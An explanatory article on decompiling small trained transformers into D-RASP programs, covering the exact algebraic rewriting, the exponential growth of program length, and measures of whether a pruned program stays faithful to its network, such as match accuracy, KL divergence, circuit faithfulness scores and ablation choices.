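# Checking whether a program decompiled from a transformer is faithful to it

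## What is a decompiled transformer program, and how does it start as an exact copy?

A decompiled transformer program is a program in a small formal language that researchers derive from the weights of a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The term comes from software engineering, where a decompiler turns machine code back into readable source code. In a transformer, matrices of learned numbers correspond to the machine code, and the source code is a list of operations on sequences, such as "average this quantity over all positions so far". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, want such programs because a short program contains the whole algorithm, so a reader can run it by hand and predict what the network will do on untried inputs.

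Such predictions are only as good as the agreement between program and network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that first rewrites the network as a program with the same outputs. This program is usually far too long to read, so the pipeline then shortens it step by step. The programs are written in the paper's own language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). The networks in the experiments are small, with one to four layers, and each learned a single task, such as sorting numbers or copying a string.

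### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one in a language model, but in the tasks here it is a letter, a number or one of a few special markers: BOS at the beginning of a sequence, SEP between question and answer, and EOS at the end. At every position the network outputs a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The token with the highest logit is the network's prediction for the next token.

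Between input and output, the network holds a vector of d numbers for each position. This vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token (a column of the embedding matrix E) and one for the position (a column of a second matrix, P). Each layer then adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The exact rewriting depends on the residual stream being the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

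Attention heads move information between positions. In each head, three learned matrices turn the residual vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j. Softmax turns the scores for all positions up to i into weights that add up to one, and the head's output at i is the weighted average of the values at those positions. The average excludes positions after i because the network has to predict them.

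In each layer, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) follows the heads and applies the same learned nonlinear function to the residual vector at each position separately. One layer norm comes before the heads and another before the MLP. Each subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The unembedding matrix U converts the final residual vector into logits.

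### Compiling and decompiling

Finite automata are a natural abstract counterpart to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a counterpart for transformers called RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program handles whole sequences at once. Its select operation compares every pair of positions and produces a table of true and false entries. For each row of the table, its aggregate operation averages the values at the positions marked true, so selecting the first two entries of [10, 20, 30] gives 15. Select and aggregate together represent an attention head, and element-wise operations, which change the value at each position separately, represent an MLP. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

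Weiss and colleagues also showed that a transformer can learn to carry out a given RASP program. A network with two layers and two heads reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on a counting task, and its attention patterns resembled the program's. However, the researchers had trained it on the program's attention patterns as well as on the answers.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates RASP programs directly into transformer weights, without training. The compiler reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable of the program. For a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", the compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions: twelve for the input, one for "this token is x" and one for the fraction. Because researchers know in advance what the network contains, it is a useful test case for interpretability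 tools.

Ordinary training gives no such labels. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the network's behaviour, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. Compiled networks are also unusual in that they have only hard attention (a head either selects a position or ignores it), often more layers than the program needs, and a much larger embedding dimension than usual, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Tracr also leaves out layer norm.

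Decompiling goes in the opposite direction, from weights to program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to generate a large dataset of weights paired with their RASP programs and trained a model on the pairs. Every network in such a dataset was compiled from a known RASP program, but nobody knows beforehand whether a short program exists for a network that learned its task from examples. Bakalova (2026), in a plain-language account with the same title as the paper, writes that before D-RASP, any RASP program could be turned into a transformer, but no method could turn a trained transformer into a program.

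### The four operations of D-RASP

Every D-RASP program starts with two variables, token and pos. At each position, token holds a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 everywhere else. Similarly, pos holds a vector with one entry per position, with a 1 for the current position and 0 everywhere else. The program builds everything else from these two variables using four operations. In the formulas, i is the current position and j is any position up to and including i.

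```
select         α(i, j) = q(i)ᵀ A k(j)     or     α(i, j) = b k(j)

aggregate      v(i) = Σ w(i, j) x(j)      summing over j ≤ i,
               where w(i, j) = exp α(i, j) / Σ exp α(i, m),  m ≤ i

element-wise   v(i) = f( v1(i), ..., vs(i) )

project        p(i) = A v(i)              or     p = b
```

Select takes a query variable, q, and a key variable, k, and uses a matrix A to compute a score for each pair of positions. If both variables are token and A is the identity matrix, the score is 1 where the two tokens are the same and 0 elsewhere. If both are pos and A is an identity matrix shifted by one, the score for each query position is highest at the position just before it. The second form of select uses a vector b instead of the matrix, so the score depends only on the key.

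Aggregate adds up one or more of these score tables, applies softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average a variable x. The element-wise operation applies a function f to one or more variables at a single position. Project turns a variable into a contribution to the output logits. The program then adds all the contributions and applies softmax. For tasks where several next tokens may be allowed, it instead applies a sigmoid, which gives each token its own yes-or-no score.

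D-RASP differs from earlier versions of RASP mainly in using softmax in aggregate. Huang and colleagues made this change so that a program could reproduce a real network's attention, in which weights can be of any size. They also relate D-RASP to C-RASP, an older dialect based on counting that theorists have used to predict which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and then solve on longer ones. D-RASP can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP when its programs are restricted in three ways: they do not use pos, they round the results of their operations to a fixed precision, and they allow only minus infinity and the logarithms of positive rational numbers as matrix entries.

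### The most frequent letter, by hand

One of the tasks in Huang and colleagues is to name the most frequent letter of a string. The network receives BOS, the string and SEP, and must output the letter. The program that they extracted has three lines, given here in simplified notation:

```
1.  share      = aggregate(no selector, values = token)
2.  scores     = project(share, 10,000 × identity matrix; special tokens count 0)
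3.  prediction = softmax(scores)
```

For the input BOS a b a SEP, the answer has to appear at SEP, the fifth position. Line 1 has no selector, so all scores are zero, and softmax gives each of the five positions a weight of 1/5. Averaging the token vectors with these weights gives each token's share of the input so far. Line 2 multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and drops the special tokens' shares.

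| At SEP | BOS | a | b | SEP | other letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| share | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| logit | 0 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The output is `a`. The factor of 10,000 makes this practically certain, because the logits of `a` and `b` differ by 2,000, so `b` has a probability of about e^(−2,000). The exception for special tokens matters on very short strings. In `BOS a SEP`, each token has a share of 1/3, so a plain identity matrix would produce a three-way tie.

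Huang and colleagues obtained this program from a network with one layer, four heads and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and an equivalent program from a network with four layers. A 16-dimensional network that had learned the two-symbol version of the task produced a program of the same form. Nothing in the program reflects the width of the residual stream, whereas earlier translations of transformers into formal logic usually produce one formula per dimension, and none of those formulas is guaranteed to be meaningful.

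A program of this sort differs from a circuit, the more common product of mechanistic interpretability. To find a circuit, researchers treat the network as a graph of components and connections and remove whatever a given behaviour does not need. The remaining subgraph shows which heads and MLPs take part, but not what each one computes, and it usually applies to only one input length and one template. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines a RASP program to accept a sequence of any length and return one of the same length. A D-RASP program without pos, like the one above, also does this, but one that uses pos works only up to the maximum length for which the network has position vectors.

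Suppose, for example, that a network must copy a string in which no token occurs twice, say 14 23 6 9, and has just written 23. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted first records at each position the token that precedes it. It then finds the position whose preceding token is 23 and outputs the token there, which is 6. This search takes one select and one aggregate, wherever the match is. A circuit for the same behaviour would need a connection from the output to every position in the string, since the match could be at any of them, so a longer string would need a larger circuit.

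A set of networks can also have a different number of distinct programs than distinct computation graphs. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on the most-frequent-letter task, identical except for their random starting points. After pruning, the networks had seven different graphs but all yielded the same program, because the program does not record which head did the averaging. There were fewer distinct programs than distinct graphs on four of the eight tasks they compared this way. On the sorting task, ten networks shared one graph but yielded two programs.

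### Rewriting a network exactly

The first, long version of a program follows from the network's weights by algebra, without any search. Elhage and colleagues had already shown the main step on transformers without MLPs, which is to multiply out the product of a network's layers into a sum with one term for each path from input to output. D-RASP turns each path into a variable.

At the input, the residual stream at position i is E·token(i) + P·pos(i), because multiplying a matrix by a vector with a single 1 picks out one column. Now consider one head in the first layer, with query matrix Q and key matrix K. Its attention score for positions i and j is

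```
(E token(i) + P pos(i))ᵀ  QᵀK  (E token(j) + P pos(j))
```

and multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Each of them is a select operation. The term with token on both sides has the matrix EᵀQᵀKE, with a row for every possible query token and a column for every possible key token, and the entry in row a and column b is the amount that this pair adds to the attention score. The other three matrices relate tokens to positions, positions to tokens, and positions to positions. All four are products of learned weights, and none contains a coordinate of the residual stream. A rotation of the stream would cancel out in the product, so the entries have a definite meaning even though the coordinates have none.

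The sum of the four selectors equals the head's attention score, and softmax therefore gives the same attention weights as in the network. The head's output is an average of values under these weights. Averaging is a linear operation, so it makes no difference whether one multiplies by the value matrix V before or after it. (V here includes the head's output matrix.) The program can average the plain token and pos vectors and leave the multiplication for later:

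```
head output at i  =  V E a1(i)  +  V P a2(i)

a1 = aggregate(all four selectors, values = token)
a2 = aggregate(all four selectors, values = pos)
```

The variable a1 is a weighted histogram of the tokens seen so far, and a2 is the same for positions.

The MLP does not split up in this way, because a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values. The exact program instead uses one element-wise operation that multiplies each variable so far by its matrix, adds the results, and applies the original MLP. This produces a new variable with d entries in the network's own unlabelled coordinates. After the first layer, the residual stream is again a sum of variables, each multiplied by a known matrix, so the same method works for the second layer.

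In deeper layers a variable corresponds to a path, such as "token, through head 3 of layer 1, through head 2 of layer 2", and its matrix is the product of the value matrices along the path. The general selector matrix is then

```
A  =  (Vq Sq)ᵀ  Qᵀ K  (Vk Sk)
```

where Vq and Vk are the products of value matrices along the query's path and the key's path. The matrices Sq and Sk depend on where each path begins: E for token, P for pos, and the identity matrix for the output of an MLP. At the top of the network, one project line per variable multiplies by the unembedding matrix U, and the sum of these lines gives the network's logits.

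For a network with one layer and one head, the complete program has 13 lines.

| Lines | Operation | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | select | token or pos as query, paired with token or pos as key |
| 5–6 | aggregate | weighted averages of token (a1) and pos (a2) |
| 7 | element-wise | the MLP, applied to token, pos, a1 and a2 |
| 8–12 | project | contributions of token, pos, a1, a2 and the MLP output to the logits |
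| 13 | softmax | the prediction, from the sum of the five contributions |

This program contains the three-line program for the most frequent letter. The shorter program consists of line 5 without its selectors, line 10 (which projects a1), and line 13 with one contribution instead of five.

Huang and colleagues prove that every transformer built like GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a D-RASP program with the same input-output behaviour if its layer norms can be made linear. One can compute this program explicitly from the network's parameters. The proof goes layer by layer, as above, and also shows that the residual stream at every layer is a linear function of the program's variables. The long program therefore reproduces the network's internal states as well as its answers.

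The condition is needed because layer norm divides by the standard deviation, which depends on the entire residual vector and can't be computed path by path. Subtracting the mean is linear and causes no trouble. If a constant can replace the standard deviation with negligible effect on the network's outputs, layer norm becomes a matrix, which can be merged into Q, K, V and the MLP. Huang and colleagues learn the constants during pruning, but in some networks the replacement changes the outputs too much. The program is an exact copy of the network with constants in its layer norms, so it differs from the original network only by the effect of that replacement.

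### How long the exact copy gets

Thirteen lines are readable, but the number of lines grows very quickly with each layer. If a layer starts with n variables, each head needs n² select lines, one for every pairing of a query variable with a key variable, and n aggregate lines, one for every variable. A layer with H heads therefore adds (n² + n)H lines. Each aggregate line also creates a new variable, so the number of variables grows from n to n(1 + H).

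The MLP adds one line and one variable in the exact translation. The program sizes that Huang and colleagues report depend on a further step, in which they try to split each MLP into a sum of smaller MLPs with one input each. They do this because a function of one variable is easier to interpret. After the split, the MLP adds one line per variable and doubles n.

For the network with one layer and four heads, n starts at 2. The heads add (4 + 2) × 4 = 24 lines and bring n to 10. The split MLP adds 10 lines and brings n to 20. Then come 20 project lines, one line for a constant bias and one for the prediction, for a total of 56. (The 13-line program above leaves out the bias line.) With four layers and four heads, every layer multiplies n by ten:

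| Layer | n at start | select lines | aggregate lines | element-wise lines | n at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

These lines add up to 16,181,614. Another 20,000 project lines, the bias and the prediction bring the total to 16,201,616, the figure Huang and colleagues give. Almost all of them are select lines, each with its own matrix. A fifth layer would add 1.6 billion more lines.

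Splitting the MLPs accounts for much of this. With whole MLPs, the small network's program has 38 lines and the large one's has 331,700. The theorem covers these programs but not the split versions, because splitting is an approximation in which Huang and colleagues fit new, smaller MLPs to recover the original outputs. Even 331,700 lines are too many to read, and the number of lines grows exponentially with the number of layers whether or not the MLPs are split. The pipeline never writes out the full program, and begins by pruning whole groups of lines.

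Both networks solve the same task, and both end up as the three-line program that averages the tokens and picks the largest share. Given the condition on layer norm, algebra guarantees that the exact copy agrees with the network, but not that the three-line program does. To get the shorter program, Huang and colleagues removed every selector and the MLP and replaced learned numbers with a scaled identity matrix. Any of these changes could have altered the output on some inputs, so they compared the program with the network on random test strings. For the one-layer network, the two gave the same answer on 99 per cent of the strings, and the program was correct on 100 per cent, both figures rounded. The network was therefore probably wrong in most of the disagreements. Because a program can solve the task better than the network and still describe the network slightly wrongly, each simplification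 needs to be tested against the network's answers as well as the correct ones.

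## Which measures show whether program and network agree?

Huang and colleagues score a program by its match accuracy, the share of test inputs on which program and network give the same response. An input counts as a match only if both give the highest probability to the same token at every position that contributed to the network's training loss. In the sorting task, `BOS 14 23 6 9 SEP` continues with `6 9 14 23 EOS`, so the two must agree on five predictions, one at SEP and one at each of the four numbers after it. Both receive the correct answer up to the current position, so an early error does not carry over into later predictions.

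Formal languages need a different rule. A formal language is a set of strings that meet a fixed condition, such as "an even number of `a`s and nothing else", and often more than one token may come next. The networks therefore output a separate yes or no for every token at each position. In the even-`a` language, the correct output is yes for both `a` and EOS after two `a`s, but only for `a` after three. Program and network match on a string only if all their yes-or-no answers are the same from BOS onwards. For a language with five letters, a string of 150 letters has 151 positions with at least six answers each (one per letter and one for EOS), so a single difference among at least 906 answers makes the whole string a mismatch.

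Task accuracy follows the same all-or-nothing rule but compares outputs with the correct answer instead of the network's. The network and the program each have a task accuracy, while match accuracy measures how often the two agree. If both give the same wrong answer on an input, both task accuracies fall, but the input still counts as a match.

### Ninety per cent on long and short answers

Because one difference is enough to fail an input, match accuracy depends heavily on the number of scored positions. Suppose program and network agree at each position with probability a, independently of the other positions. Their match accuracy over L positions is then a to the power L:

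| Agreement per token | 1 token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 22.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 86.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

A match accuracy of 90 per cent over 100 tokens requires per-token agreement of about 99.9 per cent (0.9^(1/100)).

Real disagreements are probably not independent, since some strings are harder than others. If program and network agree on 99.9 per cent of tokens, a string of 150 tokens contains 0.15 disagreements on average. If no string contains more than one, 15 per cent of strings are mismatches. If the disagreements instead fill whole strings, only 0.1 per cent are. The match accuracy can therefore lie anywhere between 85 and 99.9 per cent, and independence gives a value near the bottom of that range. Conversely, if all we know is that 10 per cent of strings are mismatches,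 program and network could differ at one token in each of them or at every token.

Tasks with a one-token answer are much easier to pass. In binary majority, the network outputs the more frequent bit in a random string of 0s and 1s, so a program that always outputs 0 agrees with a perfect network about half the time. A constant guess would agree about 4 per cent of the time if the task were to find the most frequent of 26 letters, and almost never if it were to copy a long string. The score can be rescaled to allow for this, so that constant guessing gets 0 and full agreement gets 1. A match accuracy of 90 per cent on binary majority then becomes (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, while on long copies it stays at 0.9. For the language of all strings of 1s, the extracted program is a constant and matches the network perfectly. A constant output is correct there because 1 and EOS may always come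 next.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless apply one threshold to every task. They call a decompilation faithful if its match accuracy is at least 90 per cent, and if several programs pass, they select the shortest. They describe the threshold as an important setting and say they chose it "based on common sense". When the task is to copy 100 tokens, the threshold permits about one disagreement per thousand tokens if the disagreements are independent, while on binary majority it permits one per ten answers. The threshold also applies to an average over string lengths, which in most tasks are spread evenly up to 150. A program that matched the network on every string of up to 135 tokens and on none of the longer ones would score about 90 per cent.

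### What two task accuracies say about agreement

Since task accuracy is easy to measure for both program and network, one might hope to compare the two numbers and skip the direct comparison. They do limit the match accuracy, but often only loosely. Let P be the share of inputs on which the program is right, N the share on which the network is right, and r the share on which both are. If every input has one right answer, the inputs fall into four groups:

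```
both right               r
only the program right   P − r
only the network right   N − r
both wrong               1 − P − N + r
```

No group can be smaller than zero, so the last line implies that r is at least P + N − 1. Program and network agree whenever both are right, which makes this a lower bound on match accuracy too. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The two middle groups differ in size by |P − N|, so together they contain at least that share of the inputs. Hence

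```
P + N − 1   ≤   match accuracy   ≤   1 − |P − N|
```

The same bounds hold for formal languages, where the one right answer is the full series of allowed sets. If program and network are each right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, the match accuracy can be anything from 80 to 100 per cent:

| Mistakes of program and network | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
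| same inputs, same wrong answers | 900 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| same inputs, different wrong answers | 900 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| different inputs | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% |

In the last row, the program reproduces none of the network's mistakes and makes 100 different ones, yet the two have the same task accuracy.

The bounds on agreement tighten as both accuracies approach 100 per cent. If program and network are each right 99 per cent of the time, they agree on at least 98 per cent of inputs, even if someone wrote the program without looking at the network. So when the network is nearly perfect, a high match accuracy is weak evidence that the program describes this network in particular.

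One pair of published figures falls outside the bounds. For the task of copying a string without repeated tokens, Huang and colleagues report a task accuracy of 1.00 for the final program and a match accuracy of 0.94. The network was right on at least 99 per cent of strings in each of the three length ranges tested. If all these figures came from the same inputs and the same scoring, the match accuracy would be at least 0.98, even allowing for rounding. They must therefore come from different samples or different ways of scoring, so the difference between task accuracy and match accuracy doesn't show whether the program or the network was wrong.

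### Fidelity in rule extraction

In the 1990s, researchers who turned trained neural networks into readable rules already distinguished between whether the rules were correct and whether they agreed with the network, which they called fidelity. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) cites a 1995 taxonomy that lists fidelity as one of four qualities of extracted rules, along with accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training runs classify the same examples the same way.

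Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input, to imitate a trained network. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's answers instead of the true ones, and generates more inputs for the network to label where needed. It always extends the branch with the most fidelity to gain. It estimates this gain by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those inputs on which the tree and network disagree.

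They then measured accuracy and fidelity on held-out examples from four data sets. The table adds the bounds that follow from the two accuracies.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Bounds on fidelity | Measured fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 66.3–97.3% | 94.1% |
| promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 78.2–97.0% | 85.7% |
| protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 85.5–97.3% | 92.4% |
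| voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 83.0–98.6% | 95.9% |

The tree and the network differ in accuracy by about three percentage points on both heart disease and promoters, but the promoter tree disagrees with its network more than twice as often as the heart disease tree does. The promoter task asks whether a stretch of DNA is a site where the reading of a gene begins. There are only two possible answers, so the tree and network must agree when both are wrong. This makes it possible to calculate from the published figures how often both were right, both were wrong, only the tree was right, or only the network was right. On promoters, both were right on about 82 per cent of examples and both were wrong on just under 4 per cent. The network was wrong on 9.4 per cent, so the tree reproduced only about 40 per cent of its errors. The tree agreed with the network on about 90 per cent of the examples that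 the network got right.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports these two shares separately for circuits in language models, as "correct agreement" and "error agreement". The split would also be useful for decompiled programs. If a network is right 98 per cent of the time, a program that is always right has a match accuracy of 98 per cent but an error agreement of zero, so the program can't be used to predict the network's failures.

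### KL divergence

Match accuracy looks only at the top token, or at which side of the yes-or-no line a score falls. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

```
KL(p, q)  =  Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )      summing over all tokens t
```

Here p is the network's distribution and q the program's. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and has no upper limit. Exchanging p and q generally changes the result. As the invented cases below show, it can rank programs quite differently from match accuracy. (The logarithm is the natural one.)

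| Network | Program | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` 51%, `b` 49% | `a` 49%, `b` 51% | no | 0.0008 |
| `a` 99%, `b` 1% | `a` 51%, `b` 49% | yes | 0.62 |
| `a` 99%, `b` 1% | `a` almost 100%, `b` e^(−2,000) | yes | about 20 |

The first program makes a different prediction from the network, although its probabilities are almost the same. The second makes the same prediction with far less confidence. The last is as confident as the three-line program for the most frequent letter. By KL divergence, that three-line program would be a very poor copy of any network that gives the second most likely letter a small probability, even if the two always predicted the same letter.

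Huang and colleagues minimise the KL divergence between the original and pruned networks while pruning, and use match accuracy to decide whether the result is acceptable. KL divergence changes smoothly as they adjust the parameters, so an optimiser can follow its slope, whereas match accuracy stays constant until a top token changes. Judging the result by match accuracy suits programs meant to describe an algorithm, but it doesn't show whether the program is as uncertain as the network when the top tokens are almost equally likely.

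In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), accuracy and KL divergence give opposite results when two of the tasks are compared. Across 24 runs on a task called Agreement, the circuits had a median accuracy of 0.777, slightly above the original model's 0.764, but their median KL divergence was 0.254, the highest of the four tasks. The circuits for identifying the indirect object of a sentence were slightly less accurate than the model (0.978 against 0.996), yet their median KL divergence was only 0.048.

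KL divergence has no natural pass mark, since an average of 0.1 can come from a slight difference on every input or a severe one on a few. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns more generally that a good average faithfulness score can hide failures on individual inputs.

### Recovered task performance

Research on circuits often asks how much of the network's performance a circuit retains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardised this kind of measurement. Their tests include sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". For each input they also prepare a counterfactual input, a changed version that may call for a different answer. They run the network on the original sentence, but give every component outside the circuit the value it would have on the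 counterfactual one. Then they measure m, the difference between the logits of the original and the counterfactual answer, and compute

```
faithfulness  f  =  (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))
```

where "empty" is the network with all components replaced. If m is 4 for the network, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. The circuit prefers the same answer as the network, only less strongly. With m = 6 it would prefer that answer too strongly, and f would be 1.25.

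A circuit usually scores better the more connections it keeps, so Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. They summarise the curve with two measures. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits had f = 0.75 at every size would have a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. If f were 1.25 at every size, the CPR would be 1.25 but the CMD would still be 0.25. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help a network perform a task, and CMD for explaining the network's whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

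Of the two, only CMD treats overshooting as an error. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that Matryoshka Attribution, a recent method for finding circuits, owed most of its lead in CPR on the benchmark to faithfulness values above 1. On the paper's own set of tasks, the same method came first on CPR and last on CMD. A circuit can overshoot because replacing the components outside it also removes those that pushed the network towards the wrong answer. The circuit can then do the task better than the network, as a program also can.

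CMD is also an imperfect measure of agreement. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method which correctly identifies components that work against the right answer will include them in its circuits. This lowers f and makes the CMD worse. Also, f depends on only two logits, so a circuit could give a third word the highest logit and still have f = 1. Match accuracy would record a mismatch in that case.

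Errors can also cancel when m is averaged over inputs before the division, so a circuit that overshoots on half the inputs and undershoots equally on the other half looks perfect. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this by taking the absolute difference between the model's and circuit's scores on each input before averaging. The choice of replacement values also affects the result. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), small, reasonable-looking changes in method often change a circuit's score significantly. Match accuracy is less sensitive to such choices once the program is finished, because the program runs without values from a second input.

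### Errors in internal activations

A measure can compare internal values instead of outputs, for example by taking the squared difference between the network's attention scores and the program's. But the size of an internal error is a poor guide to its effect. Adding 5 to every score in one row of an attention table produces a squared error of 25 per entry in that row, yet softmax gives exactly the same weights as before. A tiny error, meanwhile, can change the answer if two tokens are almost tied.

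Comparing the attention weights themselves avoids the problem with softmax. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes short programs that imitate single attention heads in language models, and measures how much each program's attention pattern overlaps with the head's. The best programs reached an average overlap of 99 per cent. Replacing a head with its program made the model worse at predicting text, but usually less so when the overlap was higher. Overlap was thus a useful guide to how much a replacement would harm the model, but measuring the harm still required running the altered model.

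Huang and colleagues also separate the two measures when they replace an MLP with a simple named function. They fit the replacement by minimising the squared error in the MLP's output, then accept or reject it by match accuracy. Internal comparisons can still show whether program and network compute the same answer in different ways, which comparing outputs can't.

### How many test inputs?

These scores are all estimates from a sample. If a program matches the network on 90 per cent of all inputs, its score on n random inputs has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), and 95 per cent of samples give a score within about 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

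| Test inputs | 95% margin around a match accuracy of 90% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ± 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ± 0.6 points |

Huang and colleagues say they measured match accuracy on independent random samples with lengths up to 150, but they don't say how many inputs they used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the scores. This matters most for programs near the threshold, such as the one for sorting, which has a reported match accuracy of 0.90. If that figure came from 1,000 strings, the true value could easily be 0.88 or 0.92.

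Selecting among programs makes the problem worse. A program with a true match accuracy of 89 per cent has about a one-in-six chance of scoring 90 per cent or more on 1,000 inputs. The pipeline produces many candidates for each network and selects the shortest that passes, which makes it more likely to select a program that passed by luck. Testing the chosen program again on fresh inputs would remove this bias.

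Even if program and network agree on all of 1,000 random inputs, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 0.3 per cent, because at that rate there is still about a 5 per cent chance (0.997^1,000) of seeing no disagreement. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports that some programs read off from specially constrained transformers gave the correct answer on every sampled test but failed on other inputs.

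## How are unneeded parts pruned without changing the behaviour?

Huang and colleagues first treat the network as a graph and prune its connections, so that they don't have to write out the full program. The input to each attention head and MLP is a sum of contributions from all the components before it, and each contribution is one connection in the graph. If they cut the connection from a first-layer head to a second-layer MLP, that MLP no longer receives the head's output, but every other component that received it still does.

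Each connection has a keep-probability between 0 and 1, which training pushes towards one end or the other. The network's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over random inputs:

```
loss  =  KL(network, pruned network)  +  λ × (sum of all keep-probabilities)
```

The sum is the expected number of connections that remain, and λ is the penalty for each one. With λ = 0.01, a connection is worth keeping only if cutting it would raise the KL divergence by more than 0.01. Like match accuracy, the first term compares the pruned network with the original network, not with the correct answers. The networks trained only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but the inputs used here are up to 150 tokens long because the program should also describe what the network does on longer strings.

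### What takes the place of a removed connection

A head or MLP still needs a complete input after one of its connections is cut, so something has to replace the missing value. Replacing a value in this way is called ablation, and there are several common choices:

| Replacement | What the receiving component gets |
|---|---|
| zero | a vector of zeros |
| mean | the average value over many inputs |
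| resampled | the value from another, randomly chosen input |
| counterfactual | the value from a copy of the input with the relevant detail changed |
| learned constant | the fixed vector that changes the network's output least |

Huang and colleagues use learned constants as replacements, a method Li and Janson (2024) introduced as "optimal ablation" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Li and Janson argue that a replacement can do damage both by deleting information, which is its purpose, and by inserting false information, which they call "spoofing".

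Suppose a network has to tell two equally common inputs apart, and only one component contains the answer. Without that component, the network can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/2, and the KL divergence from the original output is log 2, or about 0.69. If the component's value instead comes from the other input, the network is certain of the wrong answer, and the divergence is infinite.

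Among replacements that do not depend on the input, the best constant always does the least damage. A resampled value is a random draw from many possible values, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of those values, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so they can't beat the best one either. (Counterfactual values depend on the input, so this argument doesn't cover them.)

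Li and Janson measured the difference on GPT-2 small, using sentences that should end with the name of the indirect object. They ablated each of the 156 heads and MLPs in turn and recorded the KL divergence from the original output.

| Replacement | Average KL divergence | Divergence with a learned constant, as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
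| mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| learned constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, at least two-thirds of the damage measured by substituting zeros, resampled values or means came from the substituted value rather than the missing information. A pruning method that used those values would keep many connections only because their replacements were harmful.

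The choice can also change how good a whole circuit looks. Researchers had already worked out circuits by hand for the indirect-object sentences and for completing "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, and Li and Janson searched for better ones. With mean, resampled and counterfactual values, they found circuits that had fewer connections than the handmade ones and a much lower KL divergence (by 84–85 per cent on the first task and 70–84 per cent on the second). With learned constants, the best circuits of the same size improved on the handmade ones by only 29 and 42 per cent, so the handmade circuits look fairly close to the best possible under this method but poor under the other three.

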